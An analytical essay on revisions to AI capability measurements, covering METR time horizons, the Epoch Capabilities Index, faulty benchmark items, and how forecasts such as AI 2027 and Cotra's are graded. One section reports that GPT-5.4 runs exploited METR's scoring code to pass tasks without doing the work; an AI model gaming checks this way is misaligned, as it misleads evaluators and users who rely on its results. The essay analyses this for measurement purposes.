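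METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, most of which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Between reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two, while most other models' horizons varied less. METR compared the methods by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The most accurate method, which gave every model the same β and let only h vary, puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

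Errors in the human times probably bias the estimate in the same direction. If the errors are random, the longest recorded times will tend to be too long, and a model that passes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Capping times at eight hours reduces this effect a little, but it doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six.

The March note therefore also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The researcher added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the time horizons rose, and projected that relationship backwards to estimate the time horizons without any errors. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjusted figure is only a rough guide, because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The projection also extends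 beyond the range the researcher could test.

### Runs that exploit the scoring code

Changing the scoring rule can affect a time horizon estimate as much as changing the curve. METR added GPT-5.4 to its page on 10 April 2026. The model's time horizon was reportedly 5.7 hours if runs that exploited the scoring code count as failures, and 13 hours if they count as successes.

Neither rule measures how often GPT-5.4 would have solved the tasks honestly, because a run in which the agent gets around the check doesn't show whether it could have done the work. The rules count every exploit as either a failure or a success, so they assume that the agent either never could have done the work or always could have. The time horizon of an equally able but honest agent probably lies in between. To find it, METR would need to repair the scoring code and run the tasks again.

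Counting exploits as failures makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work to the agent, because a fake solution is worth nothing to them. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might prefer the higher figure, which counts exploits as successes, as a cautious upper estimate. Comparing models requires applying the same rule to each and reviewing their runs with equal care. Any exploit the reviewers miss still counts as a success, so a later search of the stored runs would usually lower the time horizon.

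### Leaving out the public tasks

Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR asks developers not to train on the public tasks, but they could still end up in training data, so the researcher recalculated the time horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

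RE-Bench accounts for nearly all of that fall. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench material. METR also notes that these are optimization problems, in which an agent has to make something run faster or score better, and that Opus 4.6 does unusually well on such problems in Anthropic's own tests too. METR suspects that the fall just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

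That explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Anthropic's answer covers the tasks themselves but not near-equivalents. Those raised scores substantially in the Olmo 3 experiments, and a check for memorized text would probably miss them. But ordinary skill would also explain the good results on other optimization problems, including ones outside METR's task set. If the skill is real, leaving out RE-Bench makes the picture of the model less complete rather than correcting it.

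The published figures and recalculations for Opus 4.6 now cover a wide range. Each of the last four rows starts from the corrected March figure.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6's runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First release, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
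| Public tasks left out, and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All of these lie within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the last one barely. But random errors should not nearly all be in the same direction. A reader who saw the published 12 hours in March had reason to expect better methods to lower it, so the figure was not an efficient forecast in the economists' sense. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices.

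### Beyond 16 hours

The task set soon could no longer measure the strongest models. METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that time it had no time horizons for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

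The formula shows why such measurements are unreliable. If a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 64 hours when β is 0.5, 40 hours when β is 0.6, and 29 hours when β is 0.7. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, and few come close, so there are hardly any results near the 50% point from which to estimate β. The estimate therefore depends on much shorter tasks, where an occasional careless failure can flatten the curve.

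METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that extend the range. The doubling time is now reportedly 3.6 months, down from 4.3 months (131 days) in January. This may reflect faster progress, but the tasks have changed too, and in January a change of tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth. The longest tasks are also the hardest to time, because timing them means paying professionals to work on each one for days or weeks. If METR estimates the lengths of most of them, as it did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in January, errors in those estimates may again raise the newest models' time horizons.

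Some of the new tasks depend on human judgement instead of an automatic check. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models also did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

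Human scoring avoids some problems with exploited scoring code, but it makes later revisions harder. A corrected program can rescore thousands of stored runs consistently. If METR's researchers become stricter, or different people do the scoring, somebody has to reread the old answers before the two sets of scores are comparable. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

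### Reanalyses by outsiders

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. They applied item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, to METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

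They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore nearly do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement in ability, even though both jumps are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

They tested their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had held out every family. Both of their statistical models beat the usual formula, which uses one β for all AI models, on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

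This matters for the January regression because both versions of GPT-4 are in that range. When a formula has the wrong shape, the point where it crosses 50% depends on the mix of task lengths, even if the model's success rate at each length stays the same. METR had just changed the mix by adding long tasks. Part of the large fall in GPT-4's time horizon may therefore come from the formula, and a small difference in ability may look like a large one in minutes. This is another reason not to read much into the slope of +0.26.

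The reanalysis also found that repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Under the usual formula, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures if the runs were independent, but the actual share was 83%. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability and plotted them without converting them to minutes, the points almost coincided with those from the usual formula. METR's chart may therefore be a good picture of general ability on these tasks even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same relationship may not hold for longer tasks. There could be another flat stretch between, say, 30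 and 200 hours, where a modest improvement would make a model's time horizon shoot up.

An earlier reanalysis of version 1.1, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also used item-response theory but focused on the trend. It fitted four growth curves that gave similar estimates for the past and matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A revision too small to matter for any one model might still change which of those curves looks best.

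On 29 November, a writer using the name ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of the human times that accounted for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried and tasks that nobody had completed. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

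The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without tilting it. METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it would if the people who gave up had kept going. Accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, which is close to a uniform increase. Even if the oldest model got the smallest increase and the newest model the largest, the correction would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole series. It would, however, offset much of the reduction that METR's March recalculations suggested for Opus 4.6, so better methods may not lower that model's time horizon.

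An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and ErnestScribbler describes a possible one that nobody outside METR can check. If stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. Because the newest models are the ones that can do the hardest tasks, their measured time horizons would be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

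## Estimating the rate of progress from scores of different ages

A trend line combines scores of different ages. Reviewers may have had two years to find mistakes in the oldest scores but only a week to check the newest, some of which come straight from a developer's announcement. If the undiscovered mistakes mostly push scores in one direction, the end of the line will be too steep or too flat, even if every model improved by the same amount.

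### Five models with equal gains

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and each one solves another 10% of a benchmark's items, starting with the easiest.

| Model | True score | Newest two still inflated | Newest two held down by faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 70% | 76% | 66% |
| E | 80% | 86% | 72% |

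In the third column, every first-release score was 6 points too high because of lenient tests, and reviewers have corrected only A, B and C. The last two gains total 26 points and the first two total 20, so progress seems to have sped up by 30%. Once reviewers correct D and E, the apparent speedup will disappear, but by then the chart will include uncorrected scores for F and G. Someone who checks the chart every year could see a new acceleration in the latest scores each time.

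In the last column, the benchmark's answer key was originally wrong for 40% of the items. The maintainers have corrected the items that A, B and C can solve, but not the harder ones, which no model could solve until recently, so the maximum score is 84%. D and E each solve another 10% of the items, but their scores rise by only 6 points each, so progress seems to have slowed by 40%.

A benchmark can have both problems, as SWE-bench Verified did while its scores were rising slowly, and their effects may partly cancel out. Old scores can also go unrevised. METR could not rerun some of its oldest models on the new tasks, so their time horizons still come from the original set.

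### Comparing scores of equal age

Economists can avoid the problem by comparing figures that statisticians have had the same amount of time to revise. In a quarterly vintage table, the three-month-old figures lie on the diagonal just to the right of the first releases. An AI researcher could likewise use each model's score as it stood three months after the model's release. If nobody had corrected the inflated scores by then, the five models would have scores of 46%, 56%, 66%, 76% and 86%. Each score would be too high by the same amount, so the gain of 10 percentage points from each model to the next would be correct.

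When measuring output growth, economists would normally take each growth rate from a single vintage of the data, because agencies sometimes restate the whole series in new prices. The figures compared still have the same ages for every growth rate, since the newest quarter's is always new and the previous quarter's is always three months old. AI models don't come out on a schedule, so the same method would compare a new score with one that might be two months old or a year old.

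Comparing scores of the same age doesn't correct them. If 40% of the answer key was wrong when each model was scored, the five models would have 24%, 30%, 36%, 42% and 48%. The false slowdown is gone, but each gain is 6 points when it should be 10. The method also assumes that three months of checking always finds the same share of the mistakes, which is doubtful now that AI helps with the checking, as it did with FrontierMath. And if newer models have seen more of the test in training, their scores will be more inflated at every age.

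The researcher also has to discard every later correction, find out what the old scores were at the chosen age, and leave out the newest models. On 1 September 2026, a three-month rule would have excluded Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and had the highest score on the index described below. If maintainers replace the test, the series will have a break whatever age the researcher chooses.

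### Joining an old test to a new one

To continue a series of scores after one benchmark replaces another, researchers need models scored on both. Percentages are awkward for this because they stop at 100, so log-odds are easier to use. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. A score of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 20% becomes −1.39.

Here are five other invented models. Model C scores 70% on the old test and 20% on the new one, a difference of 2.23 in log-odds. Adding 2.23 to the log-odds of every score on the new test gives the fourth column.

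| Model | Old test | New test | Joined through C | Joined through B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | – | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| B | 50% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D | – | 50% | 2.23 | 1.71 |
| E | – | 80% | 3.62 | 2.57 |

When the two tests are joined through C alone, the gain per model jumps from 0.85 to 1.39 where the new test begins. B also took both tests, and from B to C the log-odds rise by 0.85 on the old test and 1.36 on the new one. The jump therefore arises because the new test spreads the same models about 1.6 times as far apart. Dividing the new test's gains by 1.6 gives the last column, which shows steady progress. With only one shared model, nobody could have distinguished a more sensitive test from faster progress.

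A mistake in the overlap affects every model that comes later. On a test with 100 items, C could easily have scored 25% instead of 20% by luck. If the tests were joined through C alone, D, E and every model after them would drop by 0.29, a third of a normal step, though the gains between them would stay the same. If the tests were joined through B and C, the test would seem even more sensitive than it is. The gains from C to D and from D to E would shrink from 0.86 each to 0.56 and 0.71 respectively, so one lucky result would make progress appear to slow.

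More shared models would reduce this risk, but developers withdraw old models, which then can't be given a new test. Old models with published weights are still available, but they are often too weak to help. If such a model solves 1 item out of 100 on the new test, solving one more would raise its log-odds by 0.7, almost a whole step in the table. Researchers can also join the two tests through a third that both generations of models were tested on, but this requires a second join, which adds its own errors.

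Including many models doesn't guarantee that two sets of scores can be compared, either. According to a secondary summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has extended Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The extended index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but so few results link the two sets of benchmarks that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

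### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, so four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark were empty. The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

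C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. In the last column of the table above, the old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and the new test has difficulty 1.71 and slope 1.6.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively, so a model would need to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

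A program estimates every capability C, difficulty D and slope α together from the scores. The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set one easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

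Adding a benchmark can therefore change the score of a model that never took it. Suppose the program's raw estimates are 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.6 for GPT-5, 0.6 for an old model and 2.8 for a new one. On the published scale, the old model scores 100 and the new one 155. Then a new benchmark raises GPT-5's raw estimate to 2.7 and doesn't change the other three. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the old model rises to 103.3 and the new one falls to 152.2. New results also change the estimated difficulty and slope of the older benchmarks, which changes the estimated capability of every model that took them. Epoch AI tells readers to expect slight shifts like these.

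Three versions of the index show how large the revisions have been. The first column contains the scores of Ho and colleagues, converted to the current scale. The second comes from a table Epoch AI published with models up to December 2025, and the third from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Ho and colleagues | Models to December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 91.4 | 96.0 |
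| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.2 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 | 153.3 |

Most of the revisions are under a point. Weak models' scores changed most, probably because few of the benchmarks are easy enough to measure them well. At the top, GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, but their margins of error overlapped so much in both versions of the scores that neither ranking meant much. A further revision followed in November, when Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian statistical model, as its *Our latest work* records.

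The index doesn't remove errors from the scores that go into it. Its formula lets scores approach 100%, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark could make them level off below that. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a ceiling of 80%, a model that solves 97.5% of the sound items will score 78%. Using this benchmark alone, the formula would place the model 6 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas its results on the sound items would place it 17 points above. Other benchmarks will offset part of the error, unless the best models are close to the ceiling on those too.

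Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had yet done well on them. This might make the newest models look too strong until later results arrive, but the effect isn't clear in the vintages. Of the six highest-scoring models in the December table that came out after GPT-5, two had fallen by about a point by September, one had fallen by 0.6, one had risen by 1.3, and two had barely moved.

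### Whether growth rates survive revision

Analysts often trust the trend more than the individual scores. This is correct when every score has the same error, since adding 5 points to each one shifts the trend line without changing its slope. For much the same reason, ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human working times barely changed METR's doubling time.

The ECI vintages also support the claim. In the older table, from December, the leading models gained 5.8 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, so the second rate was about 2.6 times the first. In the newer table, from September, the rates are 5.8 and 13.9, a ratio of about 2.4. Some of this stability comes from the definition of the scale, which sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, because most of the time between their releases falls within the second period.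 But the definition doesn't fix the earlier rate or the ratio between the two rates.

This is also some evidence against the mixed-age explanation for the recent acceleration. If scores from late 2025 had been high only because nobody had checked them, the acceleration should have faded over the next eight months. However, contamination seldom leads to a correction, so the scores it inflates can stay inflated as they age.

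The choice of models and dates affects the estimated rate of progress more than the revisions do. Epoch AI first reported growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. That analysis used data going back to December 2021, though Epoch warned that estimates from before 2023 were very uncertain. In September 2026 it started the data with GPT-4 instead and separated reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, from the rest. The rates were then 6 and 14 points a year. The reported speed-up rose from a factor of 1.9 to 2.3, although the scores had hardly changed.

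In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tried several ways of choosing models, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated, however Epoch AI prepared the data. For these, the best fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, grew steadily. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

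The claim fails when the revision depends on a model's release date or ability, as it did when METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and the trend became steeper. A trend is also sensitive to its newest points. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied on the company's version of the ECI, and Globaia reports that METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders have had the least chance to check those models.

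Growth estimates are even less reliable over short periods. If growth is 14 ECI points a year, revising the newest model's score by one point changes measured growth by 7% over a year but by 29% over a quarter. Quarterly economic figures have the same weakness, and revisions turned the reported 1973 rise in American consumer spending into a fall.

### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

Even perfectly accurate scores might not be enough to measure how fast AI is improving. Saying that progress is twice as fast as before assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point at the bottom. Nobody has shown that a rise from 120 to 130 on the ECI represents the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

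How large a gain in METR's time horizon appears depends heavily on the scale used. The horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In hours, that increase was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eleven from a horizon of a few seconds up to Opus 4.5.

The ECI could be stretched in a similar way. If GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were 27 points apart instead of 11, and the rest of the scale were unchanged, every model would keep its rank but the acceleration would disappear. The only thing that rules out such a scale is the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Ho and colleagues chose their formula for its simplicity, and real benchmarks follow it only approximately.

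The scale may also measure different things than it used to. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many recent ones test mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hard to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are used, by recalculating it from benchmarks in a single field. If the index has come to rely more on what new models do best, progress on it will speed up even if general progress doesn't.

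Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. It agrees that a rate of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but says that a change in the rate does indicate faster or slower progress. Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by 1.23, wherever the model starts. Growth of 6 points a year therefore multiplies the odds by 3.5 each year, and growth of 14 points multiplies them by 19. This makes "more than twice as fast" a testable claim about the odds of success on benchmark items.

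The reply works for that narrow statement if the curve fits, but it doesn't extend to usefulness or intelligence. Epoch AI itself warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), it calls the index very useful for detecting acceleration but doesn't settle what the index measures. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. This is encouraging, but METR's tasks also consist largely of programming, and its formula uses the same kind of curve, so the two measures could share a distortion.

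Some comparisons between models can be made in time instead of points. In the September data, the Chinese model Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the leading models. Stretching the scale wouldn't change that gap. Revising the scores might, because GPT-5.3 Codex, released a month before GPT-5.4 Pro, scored only 1.1 points below Kimi K3.

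## Judging forecasts: which version of the score counts

Analysts can re-estimate a trend whenever the scores change, but a forecast is fixed on the day it is made. If the outcome has several published values, the forecaster's grade depends on which one the grader picks.

Economists call the value a forecast is judged against the "actual". The four main candidates are the first release; the figure at a fixed age, such as three months after the first release; the last figure published before the agency changed its definition, which includes corrections up to that point; and the latest available figure. Croushore (2006), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, treats this choice as a problem in its own right.

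The choice of version can change which forecaster wins. Suppose that in November 1965 two people forecast how much American output would grow between the third and fourth quarters, and one expected 1.5% and the other 2.2%.

| Actual | Growth | Error of the 1.5% forecast | Error of the 2.2% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, February 1966 | 1.4% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Three months later, May 1966 | 1.9% | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
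| February 2008 | 2.4% | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

The lower forecast was clearly better in February 1966 and slightly worse by May. For the remaining candidate, the grader would look up the last figure published before the headline series switched to gross domestic product in the early 1990s.

### What the forecaster could see

The version of the data used to make the forecast also matters. Suppose growth typically changes by 2 points from one quarter to the next, in an unpredictable direction. A simple forecasting rule is to expect next quarter's growth to equal this quarter's. At the time, a forecaster sees this quarter's growth with a typical measurement error of 1.5 points, so the forecast is typically off by √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. Years later, an economist tests the same rule on revised data, which no longer contain the measurement error, and finds a typical error of 2 points,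 which is 20% smaller.

Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that standard measures of forecast error can be "deceptively lower" when a model uses the latest-available data instead of the data available at the time. They concluded that anyone comparing a new model with forecasts made in real time should give the model only the data available when those forecasts were made. The data version didn't matter for every question they studied, but it did affect how many past quarters a model should use, and it could affect measured accuracy when the test covered only five years of quarterly data.

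Five years of quarterly data yields twenty forecasts, more than most AI forecasters have had graded on any one measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. When a forecaster has so few graded forecasts, changing the recorded outcome of one or two questions can change their whole record.

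Stark and Croushore's advice is about the data that go into a forecast, and a grader can follow it with any of the four actuals. ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models predict events, combines real-time forecasts with the latest-available actual. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench* that all its questions are about the future, so no model can have access to revised data in advance. Some questions come from databases, such as one that counts protests in Niger, and ForecastBench scores these against the newest value in the database. The grade for a seven-day forecast can therefore change long after the seven days end.

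### The case for the first release

The main argument for grading on the first release is that the forecaster was predicting a published number and should be graded on that number. For example, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defined her January 2026 forecast as the longest time horizon "reported as of Dec 31, 2026". But forecasters often use a published number as a stand-in for what AI can do. Cotra mentioned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that these would somewhat change what it measured, but said she wasn't thinking too hard about that. Someone who only wanted to predict METR's next publications would have had to think about those changes.

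A first-release grade can penalize forecasters for benchmark mistakes they couldn't have foreseen, which seems as unfair as penalizing them for unforeseeable corrections. When a mistake was foreseeable, this grade rewards forecasters for anticipating it, which is a real forecasting skill but not the one most readers care about. For example, someone who suspected in early 2025 that many SWE-bench Verified tasks were unfair could have correctly forecast a low score without knowing anything about future models.

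A more practical argument for using the first release is that bets have to end. Once that release has settled a bet, nobody has to reopen it when a benchmark's maintainers find another mistake. This argument is convincing only if everyone agrees on which release was first and whose score counts, and often they don't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the organizers had written up the results. The change doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%.

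First releases also tend to overstate the best result so far. Suppose five models all have a true time horizon of 10 hours, and each measurement is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The highest of the five will typically be about 16 hours, because the highest measurement is usually one with an upward error. If the question counts the highest figure ever reported, a later correction won't lower the answer.

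### The case for the corrected value

The argument for using the corrected value is that a government or company asking about next year's scores wants to know what AI will be able to do, and errors in an answer key have no bearing on that. But correcting the key may remove only a small part of the gap between a score and useful ability. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Neither time horizon is the "true" one, so a forecast of ability has to specify the kind of work.

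The argument also assumes that the corrected score is closer to the ability in question. That is usually true when someone has fixed a test's mistakes and changed nothing else, although fixing only some of them can make a score less accurate. It is much less clear when a new test has replaced the old one. This is a reason to use the last score from before a change of definition rather than the latest one available.

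Grading forecasts against corrected scores removes some luck from a forecaster's record. But a correction may take years and may itself be revised, and somebody has to decide which corrections to accept. Often there is no corrected score, since contamination rarely leads to one, and OpenAI didn't publish the labels that others would need to rescore SWE-bench Verified.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 participants and included two benchmarks in which reviewers later found many faults. Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the best model's score on the sound items alone.

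| Benchmark | Median forecast | Published result | Estimate for sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | up to 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 89–97% |

The FrontierMath estimate is the published result divided by 57%, the share of problems in Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI left unchanged in 2026. It is an upper limit because the model may have passed some faulty problems. The SWE-bench range depends on how many faulty tasks the model passed.

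Compared with the published results, forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics and 7 points too high about programming. Compared with the estimates, they were too low on both, possibly by 31 points on mathematics. The second comparison is fair only if they were predicting the share of sound problems that AI could solve. If they had extended the trend in published scores, their forecasts reflected the faults too, and the grader should also divide the 40% mathematics forecast by 57%. That gives 70%, which is accurate again. Dividing the 88% programming forecast by SWE-bench Verified's ceiling of 83.6% gives 105%, which no model could score.

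The difference matters because people draw conclusions from such grades. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the participants' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. It says one might naively conclude that AI was on track for that date, since the participants had been about right on benchmarks. Someone who read the forecasts as predicting scores on valid problems would conclude that AI was ahead of schedule.

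Epoch AI wrote about the survey before OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80%, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and 87% of the tasks had been solved at least once by the many models it had tested. OpenAI's later figure of 16.4% weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. If the 87% figure is right, models had passed at least 17 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously faulty.

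### AI 2027 and the 85% forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, which describes AI companies automating their own research within about two years. In a footnote, it forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's co-authors explained that "mid 2025" was meant as the end of August. By then the best published score was 74.9%. In *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of comments on new scores, tdko pointed to the shortfall as evidence that progress was behind the scenario.

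On first releases, then, the forecast was 10 points too high. The footnote gave no starting score, so it is harder to say how much slower progress was than forecast. Aaron Staley, another commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, noted that the public leaderboard had scores of 62.4 to 65% when the scenario came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored 70.3%, but by making several attempts in parallel and choosing among them. Claude Sonnet 4 later reached 80.2% by the same method.

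Using single attempts, the score rose from 62.4% to 74.9%, a gain of 12.5 points, or 55% of the 22.6 points forecast. Using parallel attempts, it rose by 9.9 points, or 67% of the 14.7 forecast. A careless grader who mixed the two methods could get a figure as low as 31% or as high as 79%.

The choice of which score to compare the forecast with matters even more because a model could not reach the predicted 85% by solving only sound tasks. At most 418 of the 500 tasks were sound, so a model would have to pass at least seven faulty ones to reach the necessary 425. The forecast was 10 points above the actual score of 74.9%, but it was much more accurate if it was about the share of sound tasks an AI could solve. If the model passed no faulty tasks, it solved 90% of the sound ones, and the forecast was 5 points too low. If it passed 38% of the faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done, it solved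 82% of the sound ones, and the forecast was 3 points too high.

None of these grades is obviously right. The forecasters named a specific benchmark and gave a percentage, which favors the first release. But they used the benchmark as a sign of how well AI could program, and the scenario depends on that ability.

Waiting for the published score to pass 85% doesn't solve the problem. In the list of results kept by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products and scores, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April 2026 and no other model scored above 80.9%. By that list, the forecast came true more than seven months late. But Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the faulty tasks, so the date depends partly on when a model became good at passing them. *Checking in on AI-2027* argued for a much shorter delay, saying that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end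 of September.

The scenario's team graded all its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* and found that progress had been at about 65% of the forecast pace. For time horizons, it compared actual results with one of the forecast growth curves after adjusting for METR's change of tasks in January 2026. This adjustment was sensible because it avoided comparing a forecast made for one set of tasks with a result from another. The overall grade also depended on how the team combined the predictions. It got 65% by weighting each category equally, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 were about computing power.

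### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra's median forecast for the longest reported time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours, and another 20% on a time horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she thought would really be about 40 hours or more.

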